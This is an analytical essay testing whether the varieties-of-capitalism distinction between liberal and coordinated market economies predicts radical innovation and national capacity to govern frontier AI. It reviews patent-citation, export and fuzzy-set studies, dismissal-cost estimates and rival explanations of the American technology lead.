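# Radical and incremental innovation regimes and the governance of frontier AI

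## Liberal and coordinated market economies and the question about AI

Varieties of capitalism is a theory about how rich market economies differ and what the firms in each kind do well. *Varieties of Capitalism* (Hall and Soskice, 2001) describes two main types. In a liberal market economy, such as the United States, firms deal with workers, investors and each other mainly through competitive markets and formal contracts. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany, firms rely more on lasting relationships, associations and negotiation. Hall and Soskice argued that liberal economies better support radical innovation, which means entirely new goods, large shifts in product lines, or major changes to production. They argued that coordinated economies better support incremental innovation, which means continuous small improvements to existing products and production processes.

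Hall and Soskice did not ask whether that difference also predicts how well a country can govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The argument that it does starts with who builds the technology. In *Income, sovereignty, and cohesion*, Herbertson, Lee and colleagues (2026), including Soskice, count AI among the fields in which Europe trails the United States and China, along with quantum computing, semiconductors and biotechnology. They put much of the blame on European institutions, which they think are better suited to refining existing technology than to creating new kinds. Frey (2025) argued similarly in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* that, in the decades after 1945, coordinated capitalism helped Western Europe catch up but became an obstacle once growth depended on invention at the frontier.

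If a country's institutions limit what its firms can invent, they may also limit what its government can do about those inventions. Hall and Soskice held a similar view of economic policy in general, believing that a government does best with policies that fit the way its firms already coordinate. *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?* (Chhangani and Kumar, 2025) attributes the split between European and American AI strategies partly to economic structure, along with regulatory philosophy and geopolitical position.

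There is also an early reason for doubt, because American AI policy has moved much faster than American economic institutions usually do. According to CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank on regulation, the federal government has turned away from a market-driven approach since the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025. It now seeks influence over the whole AI technology chain, which brings it closer to China's approach. Meanwhile, California and New York have passed laws in the spirit of the earlier Biden policy. A theory that classes the United States as market-led would not predict the federal government's shift.

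### Five problems that every firm has to solve

Hall and Soskice built the theory from the individual firm. A firm needs the cooperation of people it cannot fully control, and no contract covers everything that might go wrong. A worker can withhold effort, a newly trained apprentice can leave for a rival, and a research partner can leave with a design. Hall and Soskice call these coordination problems and sort them into five areas. Their comparison of Germany and the United States describes the 1990s, and some of the conditions it describes were already changing as they wrote. For example, the large German banks were selling their stakes in industrial companies.

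Wage setting is one area in which the two kinds of economy differ. German trade unions and employers' associations bargain industry by industry, generally following a settlement from the engineering sector, where the union is strong. Workers with equivalent skills therefore earn much the same across an industry, which makes it hard for firms to poach them from one another. American employers mostly negotiate pay with individual workers. Unions and employers' associations in the United States are not broad enough to coordinate wages across the economy, so competition and macroeconomic policy must contain wage inflation.

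A firm that pays to train an apprentice may lose the apprentice to a competitor that paid nothing. German employers' associations and unions reduce this risk by jointly supervising a publicly subsidised apprenticeship system. They press large firms to take apprentices and negotiate skill categories for each industry, so that a qualification has value to other firms. American firms lack that protection and rarely invest in long apprenticeships. Schools and universities there teach general skills, which suit workers who expect to change employers several times.

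German companies raise what Hall and Soskice call patient capital, money on terms that do not depend on current profits. Investors can be patient only if they have some way to learn what is happening inside the company. German investors could do so because firms owned shares in one another, sat on one another's supervisory boards and belonged to industry associations that knew the business well. American investors usually have only public information, so they watch published earnings and the share price. If the price falls, managers may face a hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires the company against their wishes. Venture capital is an exception, because venture investors buy part of a young, risky firm and have the expertise to monitor it directly.

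Relations between firms differ just as much. German companies often finance research jointly with help from semi-public research institutes, and their industry associations write common technical standards. German courts accept unusually open-ended contracts between firms if the terms rest on the relevant industry association's standards. American courts read contracts strictly, and American antitrust law discourages cooperation. Until the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, companies that worked closely together risked lawsuits for triple damages, and Hall and Soskice cite an estimate that only 1 to 7 per cent of private research spending went to collaborative projects. Technology spreads in the United States when scientists change jobs or companies sell licences. Companies often compete in the market to set a standard, and the winner licenses its technology to the others.

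The last area is the firm's relationship with its own employees, who know things about the work that managers do not. German employees elect works councils with considerable authority over layoffs and working conditions, and they have representatives on the supervisory board. Top managers therefore have to win agreement for major decisions. This protection makes it less risky for workers to share what they know and to learn skills that only their current employer needs. An American firm does not have to set up a works council, and its top managers normally have unilateral control, including wide freedom to hire and fire.

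### How institutions could favour one kind of innovation

Small improvements come largely from people who already make, supply or use the product. A machinist needs enough training to notice that a step in producing a part could be saved, and enough freedom on the job to try it. The machinist also needs job security, since the saved step may be part of their own job. A German firm can offer that security because its investors do not force it to cut staff in every bad year. Suppliers and customers who expect to deal with the firm for a long time also suggest improvements. Over the years, everyone involved builds up what Hall and Soskice call specific assets, such as detailed knowledge of one company's machines, which lose most of their value in any other use.

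These arrangements hinder a firm that needs to do something quite different. Everyone with a say in the decision considers how reorganising would affect them. Long job tenures make it hard to bring in many people with new expertise at once, and cross-shareholdings make it hard to buy a company that already has the new technology.

An American firm that wants a new product line can hire specialists, knowing it can release them if the product fails. It can also buy a smaller company that has the technology, or poach that company's staff. A few senior managers can impose the new strategy on the whole organisation. Scientists and engineers with an idea of their own can take it to a venture capitalist. Workers in such an economy sensibly invest in switchable assets, above all general skills that many employers want. But people with short tenures and little security have less reason to work on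 small improvements to their employer's existing products.

Hall and Soskice defined radical and incremental innovation by the size of the change, but then classified whole industries as one or the other. They counted biotechnology, semiconductors, software development and complex systems such as telecommunications and defence equipment as radical, and machine tools, engines and consumer durables as incremental. These labels are rough, since most new versions of a software product are improvements to an old one. The book's main evidence on innovation nevertheless depends on them, because it is patent data in which Germany and the United States have almost opposite specialisations across these industries.

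The resulting pattern is called comparative institutional advantage, meaning that a country's institutions make its firms relatively better at some activities than at others. A country could be ahead of its rivals in both kinds of innovation and still have a comparative advantage in only one of them. Herbertson and colleagues report, for example, that the number of incremental patents has surged in the United States since 2000 while Europe's has stagnated. This is evidence against the view that Europe leads the world in incremental innovation, but it does not settle whether Europe specialises in it relative to the other things it does, which is the only question that bears on the 2001 theory.

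### Why the parts are said to reinforce each other

Hall and Soskice's concept of complementarity suggests that Germany could not simply add venture capital and keep its other institutions unchanged. Two institutions are complementary when each works better because the other is present. Their standard example is patient finance and long-term employment. A firm whose investors punish one poor year cannot credibly promise its staff a job for decades, and without that promise the staff have little reason to acquire skills that only this firm can use. The American pair is easy dismissal and mobile capital. Easy dismissal does less damage to employment where capital moves quickly into new ventures that are hiring.

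If complementarity is real, countries should cluster into those that use market arrangements in several areas and those that use them in few. Hall and Soskice checked this for two areas by plotting the strength of employment protection against the size of the stock market in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. They found pronounced clustering, with some variation within each group. This evidence is at best suggestive, because countries would also cluster if they had copied their laws from each other, and Hall and Soskice note that many liberal economies were once British colonies.

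In recent work, Soskice, Herbertson and colleagues keep the idea of complementarity but argue that the way European institutions fit together blocks "first-mover innovation", their term for breakthrough technologies. Venture capital is their clearest case. European venture investment averaged 0.3 per cent of GDP over the decade to 2024, less than a third of the American level. They attribute the shortage mainly to weak demand, because investors expect labour rules, fragmented markets and other barriers to stop young firms from growing. If so, the usual remedy of supplying more money would change little on its own.

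This is a shift from 2001, when Hall and Soskice wrote that they were not arguing for the superiority of either type of economy and pointed to satisfactory long-run growth in both. By 2026, Soskice and his co-authors were describing Europe as stuck in a trap and proposing that a group of willing governments jointly commit to reform.

### A firm that must drop one product and build another

For example, a company might have 1,000 people working on a product that has failed, and want to close the product line and hire a new team with different skills. In this example, average pay is €6,000 a month in both Germany and the United States.

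*Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2025) estimates what such closures cost large listed companies, using about 250 restructuring plans. The average cost was 31 months of pay per dismissed employee in Germany and 7 months in the United States. At those rates, the imaginary company would pay €186 million to drop the product in Germany and €42 million in the United States.

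Restructuring also takes longer in Germany. Works in Progress' *Why Europe doesn't have a Tesla* (2026), a magazine essay that blames European labour law for the innovation gap, describes the German procedure. The employer must rank staff by age, length of service, family obligations and disability, and dismiss those with the weakest social claim to the job. If it advertises a similar job elsewhere in the company, the dismissals are usually invalid. A large round of departures also requires negotiation with the works council, a waiting period and a "social plan" with further compensation. Coatanlem and Coste found that companies announcing sizeable plans in Germany expected to need 4.3 years on average to complete them. American companies, they write, take weeks or months. Until the old team has gone, the German company may be paying two teams. Many of the specialists it wants to recruit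 also have secure jobs elsewhere.

Dismissal costs matter little to a company whose projects rarely fail. If a project has, for illustration, a 10 per cent chance of failure, the expected cost of dismissals is 10 per cent of 31 months, or about 3 months of pay per employee in Germany, against less than 1 month in the United States. At an equally illustrative 80 per cent, the figures are about 25 months and 6 months, so the German disadvantage grows from roughly 2 months of pay to 19. This gives a manager in Germany a good reason to prefer improving an engine to developing a new kind of machine, even without a cultural dislike of risk.

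Coatanlem and Coste use Meta as a real example. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023, together about a quarter of its workforce, and had carried out most of the second round by May. They present the layoffs at large American technology companies as a response to the success of ChatGPT, after which the companies hired thousands of AI engineers. The timing only partly supports this, because Meta announced its first round three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Meta still cut jobs quickly, whereas Volkswagen's works council blocked the closure of three German factories in 2024, according to Works in Progress, and after strikes the company agreed to rule out compulsory redundancies until 2030.

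These estimates warrant some caution. Coatanlem and Coste campaign for looser dismissal rules for high earners. Their German average is based on 18 plans and their American one on 22, some of which also covered staff in other countries. The 4.3 years is a forecast by the companies, and there is no matching American dataset. A German firm can also pay to cut jobs faster. In December 2024 the software company SAP announced a plan to shed almost 3,500 German jobs by the following March, nearly all through early retirement and voluntary departures. Still, a fourfold gap in cost would remain even with considerable measurement error.

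The more serious problem for the theory is that dismissal costs do not follow the division between liberal and coordinated economies. Coatanlem and Coste put the cost at 3.3 months of pay in Denmark and 2.5 in Switzerland, both below the American figure, and at 10 in Sweden. Hall and Soskice class all three countries as coordinated. Britain, which they class as liberal, is at 18. The Swiss figure is uncertain because it draws on a handful of cases over 25 years, but the Danish one fits what is known of Danish law. Employers there can dismiss people almost at will, and the state supports the unemployed generously and pays for retraining, a combination known as flexicurity. So a country can have much of the coordinated model without the high dismissal costs that the example mainly relies on.

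### Which countries belong where

Hall and Soskice sorted the larger OECD countries as follows.

| Group | Countries |
|---|---|
| Liberal market economies | United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland |
| Coordinated market economies | Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Austria |
| Ambiguous position | France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece, Turkey |

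They thought that the ambiguous countries might form a separate "Mediterranean" type, with a history of heavy state intervention, some non-market coordination in finance and more liberal labour relations. France, for example, fits neither main group. Many heads of large French firms went through the same few elite schools and then the civil service, so they have closer ties to the state than to the rest of their own company.

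Countries in the same group also differ. German firms cooperate within an industry, while Japanese firms cooperate within a *keiretsu*, a family of companies from different industries, and compete hard against other firms in their own industry. Hall and Soskice expected this to make Japan good at moving technology between industries and at large-scale production of machinery and electronics, but weaker than the United States at radical innovation.

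The authors called their approach "still a work-in-progress". They treated the two types as ideal poles of a spectrum, with real countries at different points between them, and held that institutions influence what firms do without fully determining it. Soskice seems to have since revised a central part of the approach. *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020* (2025) reports that his later research on national innovation systems led him to take the United States out of the liberal group and create a third category. If that is right, the standard example of a liberal economy is a poor guide to what the other five liberal economies can do, and comparing the United States with Germany is a weak test of the theory.

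China does not appear in the table. Hall and Soskice concentrated on developed economies, although they thought their approach should have some relevance elsewhere. The omission mattered little for most of the industries they studied in 2001, but China is one of the two leading countries in AI.

A country's type is also a limited guide to its companies, because companies can go abroad. Hall and Soskice expected firms to place each activity in the country whose institutions suit it, a practice they called institutional arbitrage. Nissan put design facilities in California, German pharmaceutical companies opened research laboratories in the United States, and General Motors located an engine plant in Düsseldorf. Hall and Soskice predicted that such moves would deepen the differences between countries, because firms that had moved for certain institutions would then defend them. Herbertson and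 colleagues find the same pattern in technology start-ups today and describe Europe as an incubator, where firms begin before they leave for the United States to grow. A European government may therefore have to regulate developers whose owners, staff and computers are mostly elsewhere.

### From innovation to government

A model counts as frontier AI only while few others can match it, so rules written for this year's frontier models may fit next year's badly. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing images, which makes it hard to give responsibility for it to any single industry's regulator.

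Governance capacity is the ability to get information from developers, set standards, enforce rules, revise them as models change, and keep the experts this requires. It is different from the amount of law a country has. A government with a short statute may learn more from developers than one with a long statute it lacks the staff to apply. Capacity is also different from will, since a government that could regulate may choose not to. The American turn that CERRE describes could be a change in will but not in capacity.

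Hall and Soskice's theory yields a prediction about governance capacity only if one accepts four claims. Each claim needs its own test, because institutions might strongly shape governments but have little effect on innovation, or the reverse.

1. National institutions shape the kind of innovation that a country's firms do well. This is Hall and Soskice's own claim, and rival explanations, such as the size of the American market, have to be weighed against it.
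2. Building frontier AI is radical innovation. Hall and Soskice put software development on the radical side, but the step from software in 2001 to today's largest models is someone else's inference.
3. The institutions that shape firms also shape which policies a government can carry out. Hall and Soskice argued this for matters such as training and regional development, where governments want firms to cooperate. They did not argue it for the control of a dangerous technology.
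4. Governing frontier AI depends on the kinds of policy at which the two types of economy differ, so that countries of the same type should have similar strengths and weaknesses in doing it. Nothing in the book of 2001 establishes this, and it is the claim on which a useful prediction about AI most depends.

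## What patent and trade data show about radical innovation

Hall and Soskice tested their claim about innovation by comparing how German and American inventions were spread across 30 technology classes, using European patents from 1983–84 and 1993–94. Germany tended to be strong where the United States was weak, and vice versa.

Their specialisation index was the percentage of a country's patents that fall in a class minus the percentage of the world's patents that do. Suppose a country's inventors file 1,000 patents, with 80 in biotechnology and 20 in machine tools. If biotechnology makes up 5 per cent of patents worldwide and machine tools make up 4 per cent, the country scores plus 3 percentage points in biotechnology (8 minus 5) and minus 2 in machine tools (2 minus 4). A country that filed ten times as many patents in the same proportions would get the same scores, which suits a theory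 of comparative advantage. No country can score above zero in every class, because its scores across all the classes add up to zero.

The index does not measure whether any particular invention was radical. The only indication is the rough label that Hall and Soskice gave to its whole industry. The choice of countries is also a weakness, because any two large economies will specialise in different things, and Germany and the United States differ in many ways besides how their firms coordinate.

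### The result without the United States

Taylor (2004), in *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation*, extended the test to all the countries that Hall and Soskice had classified. The theory predicts that liberal economies will have the higher specialisation index in every technology class it associates with radical innovation, and the lower one in every class it associates with incremental innovation. Taylor found that several decades of patent data did not support the theory.

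He found that the supporters' evidence for the theory depended heavily on including the United States in the liberal group. One unusual country can create a pattern for a whole group. For example, if the United States has an index of plus 10 in some technology class and each of the other five liberal economies has minus 1, the group's average is slightly positive even though five of its six members have negative scores.

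Taylor also weighted patents by forward citations, which avoided the need to label whole industries. Forward citations are the citations a patent receives from later patents, and researchers treat them as a rough measure of the patent's importance. He found little of the predicted pattern in the weighted patents or in scholarly publications, whether or not he weighted the publications by citations.

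Taylor found that the liberal pattern disappears when the United States is excluded. A defender of the theory could object, with some justification, that this removes the best example of a liberal market economy, and that some of the other five patent so little that a few companies can move the average. But Hall and Soskice put all five at the liberal end of their spectrum, so a weaker version of the American pattern should appear in them if liberal institutions produce it. When a result depends heavily on one country, anything peculiar to that country, such as the size of its market, could explain the result as well as its institutions do.

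### What a citation count measures

Much of the later research relies on patent citations. Meelen, Herrmann and Faber (2017), in *Disentangling patterns of economic, technological and innovative specialization of Western economies*, point to earlier studies which found that highly cited patents had particularly high economic value and underlay many later inventions. This is good evidence that citations track importance, but weaker evidence that they track radicalness in Hall and Soskice's sense, which concerns the size of the change. A modest improvement that every manufacturer has to adopt will collect many more citations than a strange new device that nobody builds on for twenty years.

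Raw citation counts also favour older patents, which have had longer to gather citations, and patents in fields where citations are more common. Researchers therefore usually compare a patent only with others from the same industry and period, and call it radical if it is among the most cited 5 or 10 per cent. Meelen and his co-authors use 10 per cent. They concede that this threshold is arbitrary, but they got much the same results at 5 per cent.

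Patent data also have a home bias. Companies tend to seek protection at their own national patent office first, so a count of US patents over-represents American inventions. About half of the filings at the US office come from Americans, whereas only 35 per cent of the filings at the European Patent Office in 2013 came from its member countries. Meelen and colleagues therefore prefer European data.

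The effect of home bias on average citations is less clear. American firms may file minor inventions at home that a foreign firm would not bother to protect there, which would lower the American average. But inventors may also know and cite the work of nearby firms more than equally good work from abroad, which would raise it. The problem mostly affects comparisons that include the United States, since firms from all other countries are foreign applicants at the US patent office and can be compared there on more equal terms.

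Some inventions do not appear in patent data. Companies keep some of them secret, and much new software cannot be patented. This gap matters here because Hall and Soskice named software development as one of their industries with radical innovation.

### Radical patents are rare in every industry

Hall and Soskice's labels, radical for biotechnology and incremental for engines, can mislead because few patents in either industry are estimated to be radical. Castaldi and Los (2008) used citation patterns to estimate the share of radical patents in each industry. Meelen and colleagues report these estimates as 5.75 per cent for biotechnology and 2.76 per cent for motors, engines and parts.

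The labels have some basis, since a biotechnology patent is about twice as likely to be radical as an engine patent. But about 94 per cent of biotechnology patents are not radical. If a country with 1,000 patents moved 100 of them from engines to biotechnology, it could expect only about three more radical inventions. A country's specialisation is therefore a very poor guide to how radical its inventions are, and a fair test has to compare countries within industries.

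In the working paper *Do 'Liberal Market Economies' Really Innovate More Radically than 'Coordinated Market Economies'?*, Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2007) called Hall and Soskice's test of their own thesis "fundamentally flawed" and proposed another based on patent citations. Their results for manufacturing as a whole led them to reject the thesis.

The journal article that Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2009) published under the same title is milder. It uses a broader set of indicators, which capture different possible meanings of "radical". One is the number of forward citations. Another is generality, which is high if the later patents that cite an invention come from many fields. A third is originality, which is high if the invention itself cites patents from many fields. Researchers usually calculate generality as 1 minus the sum of each field's squared share of the citations. If all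 the citations to a patent come from one field, its generality is 0. If they are split evenly between two fields, it is 1 minus (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. Originality works the same way for the citations that a patent makes.

The article concludes that the thesis fails as a general rule but holds in a substantial number of industries and on one important dimension of radicality. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the working paper's conclusion was about manufacturing in general, and the article repeats it before turning to the industries and the measure on which the thesis does better. Readers have drawn different lessons from the article. Meelen and colleagues list it both among studies that give the theory at least partial support and among those that are critical of it.

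Meelen and colleagues report a pattern in the exceptions. Liberal economies were more radical in some high-tech industries, and coordinated economies were more radical in some medium-high-tech ones. Hall and Soskice would expect the first result, but the second is awkward for their theory, which gives no reason for coordinated economies to produce more of the radical inventions in any industry. Countries might simply make more of the important inventions in the industries they already concentrate on. With several measures and many industries, some comparisons will also favour the theory by chance.

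Herrmann, one of Meelen's co-authors, had earlier used a database of pharmaceutical innovation projects to compare British and German firms, and found no significant difference in their innovation strategies. Pharmaceuticals should be a favourable case for the theory, and Britain is the largest liberal economy after the United States.

### What countries export

Patents record inventions, but comparative advantage usually refers to what a country sells, so several researchers have tested the thesis on trade data. Allen, Funk and Tüselmann (2006) ranked countries by their exports in narrowly defined sectors and found the rankings broadly consistent with the theory, with some notable exceptions.

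Schneider and Paunescu (2012) first checked whether the countries were still in the right groups. Most earlier tests had used Hall and Soskice's list, but they classified each country from data on its institutions between 1990 and 2005. The Netherlands, Denmark, Finland and Sweden had moved furthest towards the liberal model. Japan came out as a hybrid, and Switzerland as liberal or nearly so. They sorted the countries by institutions rather than export results, so they were not rescuing the theory by moving countries whose exports did not fit it.

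They found significant differences in export specialisation only between the liberal economies and a core group of coordinated ones. When they divided exports into four high-tech and five medium-high-tech sectors, the differences fit the theory but were often not statistically significant. Meelen and colleagues, who describe these results, add that the broader comparison may be misleading because one very large sector can dominate a group.

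Export data also have drawbacks as evidence of innovation. A multinational company can do its research in one country and manufacture in another, nearer to its customers or to cheap supplies. The exports then count for the country with the factory, although the institutions in Hall and Soskice's argument affected the research. Export figures also include goods that only pass through a country's ports. Much of what Belgium and the Netherlands export arrived from overseas on its way to other European countries.

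### Testing combinations of institutions

Hall and Soskice expected the best results from countries whose institutions all follow the same logic. Comparing two groups of countries cannot test this well, because it hides countries whose institutions mix different logics. Fuzzy-set comparison is designed for such mixtures. The researcher gives each case a score between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs to a set, such as countries with coordinated employment relations. A case's score for a combination of sets is its lowest score on any of them, so a country that scores 0.9 on employment relations, 0.8 on training and 0.3 on corporate governance scores 0.3 for the combination. The researcher then searches for combinations whose members almost always have a certain outcome.

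Unlike ordinary regression, it allows for several routes to the same outcome. It also does not assume that if a combination leads to success, its opposite leads to failure.

Researchers applied the method to 14 manufacturing industries in 22 OECD countries between 1995 and 2003. They scored each country in the five areas Hall and Soskice had described. They treated an industry as radical in a country if highly cited patents, meaning the top 5 per cent for the industry and year, were more common there than in the country's industries on average.

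The outcome was each industry's contribution to the country's trade balance, which takes account of imports. Suppose a country's exports and imports are €100 billion each, and it exports €30 billion of electronics but imports €28 billion, mostly components. An index based on exports alone would show it as highly specialised in electronics. The contribution of electronics to the trade balance is only €2 billion, or 1 per cent of total trade, which is nearer to the value the country itself adds.

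One of the three combinations associated with strong trade performance was coordination in all five areas with little radical innovation, as Hall and Soskice predicted for coordinated economies. Austria was the typical case. They also predicted that liberal economies would gain an advantage by combining liberal institutions in every area with radical innovation, but this combination did not reliably lead to one.

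The other two combinations mixed liberal and coordinated institutions, and in both, the industries that did well in trade were those with many radical patents. In Germany, institutions were coordinated except in corporate governance, which reforms in the 1990s had made more liberal. Its successful industries included pharmaceuticals, chemicals and motor vehicles. In Japan, Ireland and late-1990s Switzerland, institutions were mostly liberal except in employment relations. The researchers explained the mixtures as cases where one institution corrects the excesses of the others. For example, pressure from shareholders may push a cautious German company to act on a new technology. This is almost the opposite of Hall and Soskice's idea that institutions work best when they match.

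Industries with little radical innovation performed poorly in trade where institutions were liberal in three or four areas, which also gives some support to the prediction about incremental innovation.

These results depend heavily on the scoring. Scoring Japan's institutions as mostly liberal would surprise many specialists, and Meelen and colleagues note that most qualitative studies place it close to the other coordinated economies. The Austrian pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the trade balance with an index based on exports alone, and again when they counted generality and originality, alongside citations, as signs of radical innovation. The German pattern survived both changes. The liberal pattern did not appear in any of these versions, so the negative finding is firmer than the positive one.

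### Three meanings of specialisation

Meelen and colleagues argue that researchers contradicted each other partly because they used "specialisation" to mean different things. A country may specialise in exporting a sector's products, in patenting in that sector, or in producing radical patents within it. Hall and Soskice's argument treats these as the same, but they are only loosely related in the data. Specialisation in exports and in patents had a correlation of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Specialisation in radical patents had a correlation of 0.23 with patent specialisation and 0.14 with export specialisation.

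Their study covers 15 countries in 1991–98 and 2000–07, with five high-tech sectors, such as pharmaceuticals and aircraft, and five medium-high-tech ones, such as machinery and motor vehicles. Following Schneider and Paunescu, they separated the four coordinated economies that had liberalised from the six they considered stable (Germany, Austria, Belgium, Norway, Switzerland and Japan). Their model controls for income per head and openness to the rest of the world, and can also control for effects specific to the United States.

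The measures for exports and patents use the same two shares as Hall and Soskice's index but divide one by the other instead of subtracting. The measure for radical patents compares a country's share of the most cited 10 per cent of patents in a sector with its share of all patents in that sector. Each ratio is then converted to a scale from minus 1 to plus 1, where 0 means no specialisation.

The table gives the estimated gap between the stable coordinated economies and the liberal economies other than the United States. A negative number means the coordinated economies specialise less, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

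| Specialisation in | High-tech, 1991–98 | High-tech, 2000–07 | Medium-high-tech, 1991–98 | Medium-high-tech, 2000–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.36* | 0.30* |
| Patents | −0.20* | −0.15* | 0.15* | 0.24* |
| Radical patents within the sector | −0.19* | −0.06 | −0.09* | 0.02 |

The theory fits the patent data best. In both periods, the stable coordinated economies patent less in high-tech sectors and more in medium-high-tech ones than the liberal economies do, and this holds even when the United States is excluded. The gaps are fairly large. If a liberal economy's share of patents in high-tech sectors matched the world's, a gap of minus 0.20 would put a coordinated economy at about two-thirds of the world's share. Bassanini and Ernst (2002) had also found a pattern that fits the theory, using research and development spending to measure specialisation and controlling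 for individual countries.

Export data support only half of the claim that coordinated economies specialise in incremental innovation and liberal economies in radical innovation. Coordinated economies do specialise in medium-high-tech exports, but liberal economies other than the United States have no clear lead in high-tech exports.

For radical patents within sectors, the theory predicts negative estimates throughout. The estimates are negative in both high-tech and medium-high-tech sectors in the 1990s, but by the 2000s they are too small to be significant. Meelen and colleagues conclude that the theory can hardly explain this kind of specialisation. That seems right for the whole period, but slightly unfair to Hall and Soskice, whose account of institutions describes the 1990s. The liberalised group is a bigger problem for their theory, because in the 2000s the Netherlands, Denmark,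 Finland and Sweden produced relatively more radical patents in high-tech sectors than the liberal economies did.

Meelen and his co-authors found no American lead over the other liberal economies in radical patents within sectors. Their estimates for the United States were all slightly negative, and none was significant. In exports, however, the United States specialised more than the other liberal economies in both high-tech and medium-high-tech sectors.

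Taylor found that support for the theory depended heavily on the United States, whereas Meelen and colleagues found that its predictions about patents by sector held without the United States. One likely reason for the difference is that Taylor left the four liberalised countries in the coordinated group. These countries hardly differ from the liberal economies in medium-high-tech patents, so including them blurs the contrast between the groups. The studies also cover different periods, with Taylor's patents dating from 1963 to 1999 and those in the later study from 1991 to 2007. Nobody appears to have rerun either test with the other's country groups and years, which would show how much each difference matters.

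Meelen and colleagues suggest why institutions might influence the fields in which a country patents but not how radical its patents are. Breakthroughs involve a good deal of luck, and events that affect many countries at once, such as high oil prices, can prompt them, so they can happen almost anywhere. National institutions matter afterwards, when they help decide whether a breakthrough leads to further work in the same place. On this view, a German laboratory is about as likely as a British one to make a radical invention in a given field, but the resulting industry may develop elsewhere. The explanation is plausible and fits the results, but the researchers did not follow inventions over time to test it.

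The favourable result on patents also has limits. Without the United States, the liberal group has only four countries: Britain, Ireland, Australia and Canada. The model leaves well over half of the variation in patent specialisation unexplained. It covers only manufacturing, so it omits most services. The OECD also classifies sectors as high-tech or medium-high-tech by their research and development spending relative to their size, which measures effort rather than the novelty of the output.

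Later work has applied the comparison between the two types of economy to newer fields. A 2023 study of 53 countries over 21 years reported that environmentally sustainable innovation is more likely in liberal market economies, where firms depend more on markets for finance. The study usefully extends the comparison to countries outside the usual list. But it looks at whether green innovation occurs without separating radical from incremental innovation, so a new kind of battery and a slightly better one can both count.

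### Which half of the thesis survives

The data support the claim about coordinated economies better than the claim about liberal ones. Coordinated economies with stable institutions concentrate on machinery, vehicles and similar sectors in both their patents and their exports, whether or not the United States is in the comparison. Liberal economies lean towards high-tech sectors in their patents, but their export advantage in those sectors comes largely from the United States.

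Both findings are about sectors. The closest available measure of radical innovation as Hall and Soskice defined it is the share of highly cited patents within a sector. By that measure, the two types of economy differed in the 1990s but no longer did by the following decade. The evidence therefore supports a cautious prediction about which industries a country will specialise in, but not the prediction that a country will produce more radical inventions because its economy is liberal.

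## Other explanations of the American lead in new technology

Britain, Canada, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand also have liberal market economies, but they do not share the American lead in high-tech exports. Several researchers therefore attribute that lead to things these five countries do not have, or have much less of. Some of these explanations are compatible with Hall and Soskice's theory, and others would replace it. They also imply different forecasts of policy, since a research budget or visa rule can change much faster than a system of wage bargaining.

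### Federal money and military buyers

New knowledge is often worth more to society than to the firm that produces it, so firms tend to do too little basic research. According to the Aspen Institute's *Innovation Competitiveness* (2025), the US federal government has responded since the Second World War by funding basic research, mostly at universities, and leaving businesses to develop and sell the results. Soskice writes in *The American Knowledge Economy* (2020) that the Department of Defense also subsidised technology companies, and that public money helped to build the cluster of firms around Stanford University where Intel began in 1968.

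Crouch, in *Models of Capitalism* (2005), argues that this military sector does not fit the liberal type. Its contractors have close, secretive relations with government departments, and it accounts for much of American strength in aerospace and computing. These relations look more like the lasting ties that Hall and Soskice associated with coordinated economies.

In *Where Do Innovations Come From?*, Block and Keller (2008) tried to measure the government's part. They examined the winners of the R&D 100 Awards, which a trade magazine gives each year to 100 new commercial products, in 12 of the years between 1971 and 2006. Private firms with no public or non-profit partner produced 83 of the 97 American winners in 1971 and 27 of 88 in 2006. Fortune 500 companies acting alone went from 38 winners to 2. Federal laboratories, many of them founded to develop nuclear weapons, became the largest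 single source of winners, usually together with a firm or a university.

Block and Keller also found that 41 of the 1975 winners and 77 of the 2006 winners had federal funding. The economist Mariana Mazzucato later wrote that these 77 innovations had been "fully dependent" on federal research support. In a 2016 Nintil blog post, *Where do innovations really come from?*, José Luis Ricón correctly objects that Block and Keller had shown only that the winners received some federal money. Mazzucato also described the 88 as the most important innovations from 1971 to 2006, although they were the American winners of a single year.

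Ricón's recount for 2006 gives 53 awards to the private sector, 27 to the public sector and 27 to mixtures of the two. It is no more reliable than the original count, because it treats foreign firms as private and adds up to 107 awards. The main disagreement is about how to credit joint projects and small firms that won grants from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, under which federal agencies set aside 2.5 per cent of their research budgets for projects that small firms propose. Ricón points out that these firms chose the projects and did the work, but neither count shows what they would have done without the grants.

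Block and Keller counted only American winners, which is a bigger gap for the comparison between countries. German prize-winning products might depend on public money just as often. The amount of federal money also cannot explain the trend, because the federal share of American research and development spending fell from about two-thirds in the three decades after the war to about one-third. Block and Keller think a change in how the money was used explains it. From the 1980s, Congress and federal agencies pushed publicly funded research towards commercial products, while large companies cut back their own laboratories.

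If this account is right, the US government has long experience of working closely with technology firms, which the label "liberal" obscures. It could therefore know a good deal about them without help from business associations, though that knowledge might be badly scattered. Block and Keller found no central plan and warned, in a passage that SSTI quotes, that five agencies could be paying 30 teams to work on the same problem without fully realising it.

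### A large market, risk finance and foreign scientists

A firm with a large home market can spread the cost of developing a product over more customers. Scale is central to Soskice's account. Britain produced brilliant science, including the discovery of the structure of DNA, but he thinks turning basic science into very large systems of production is an American ability. The American market is large partly because the Supreme Court stopped states and cities from protecting local companies against competitors from elsewhere in the country.

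A country does not need to be large to invent a lot per head. In *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, Taylor (2018) compares countries by patents per person, weighted by citations. The United States ranks first, and the next most innovative countries are Japan, Sweden, Canada, Switzerland and Germany. Of these five, Sweden and Switzerland are small, and all but Canada are coordinated economies. A large market may still matter later, when a firm tries to turn an invention into a giant company. Market size also matters for policy, because a government with a large market can make demands of foreign developers who want access to it, whatever type of economy the country has.

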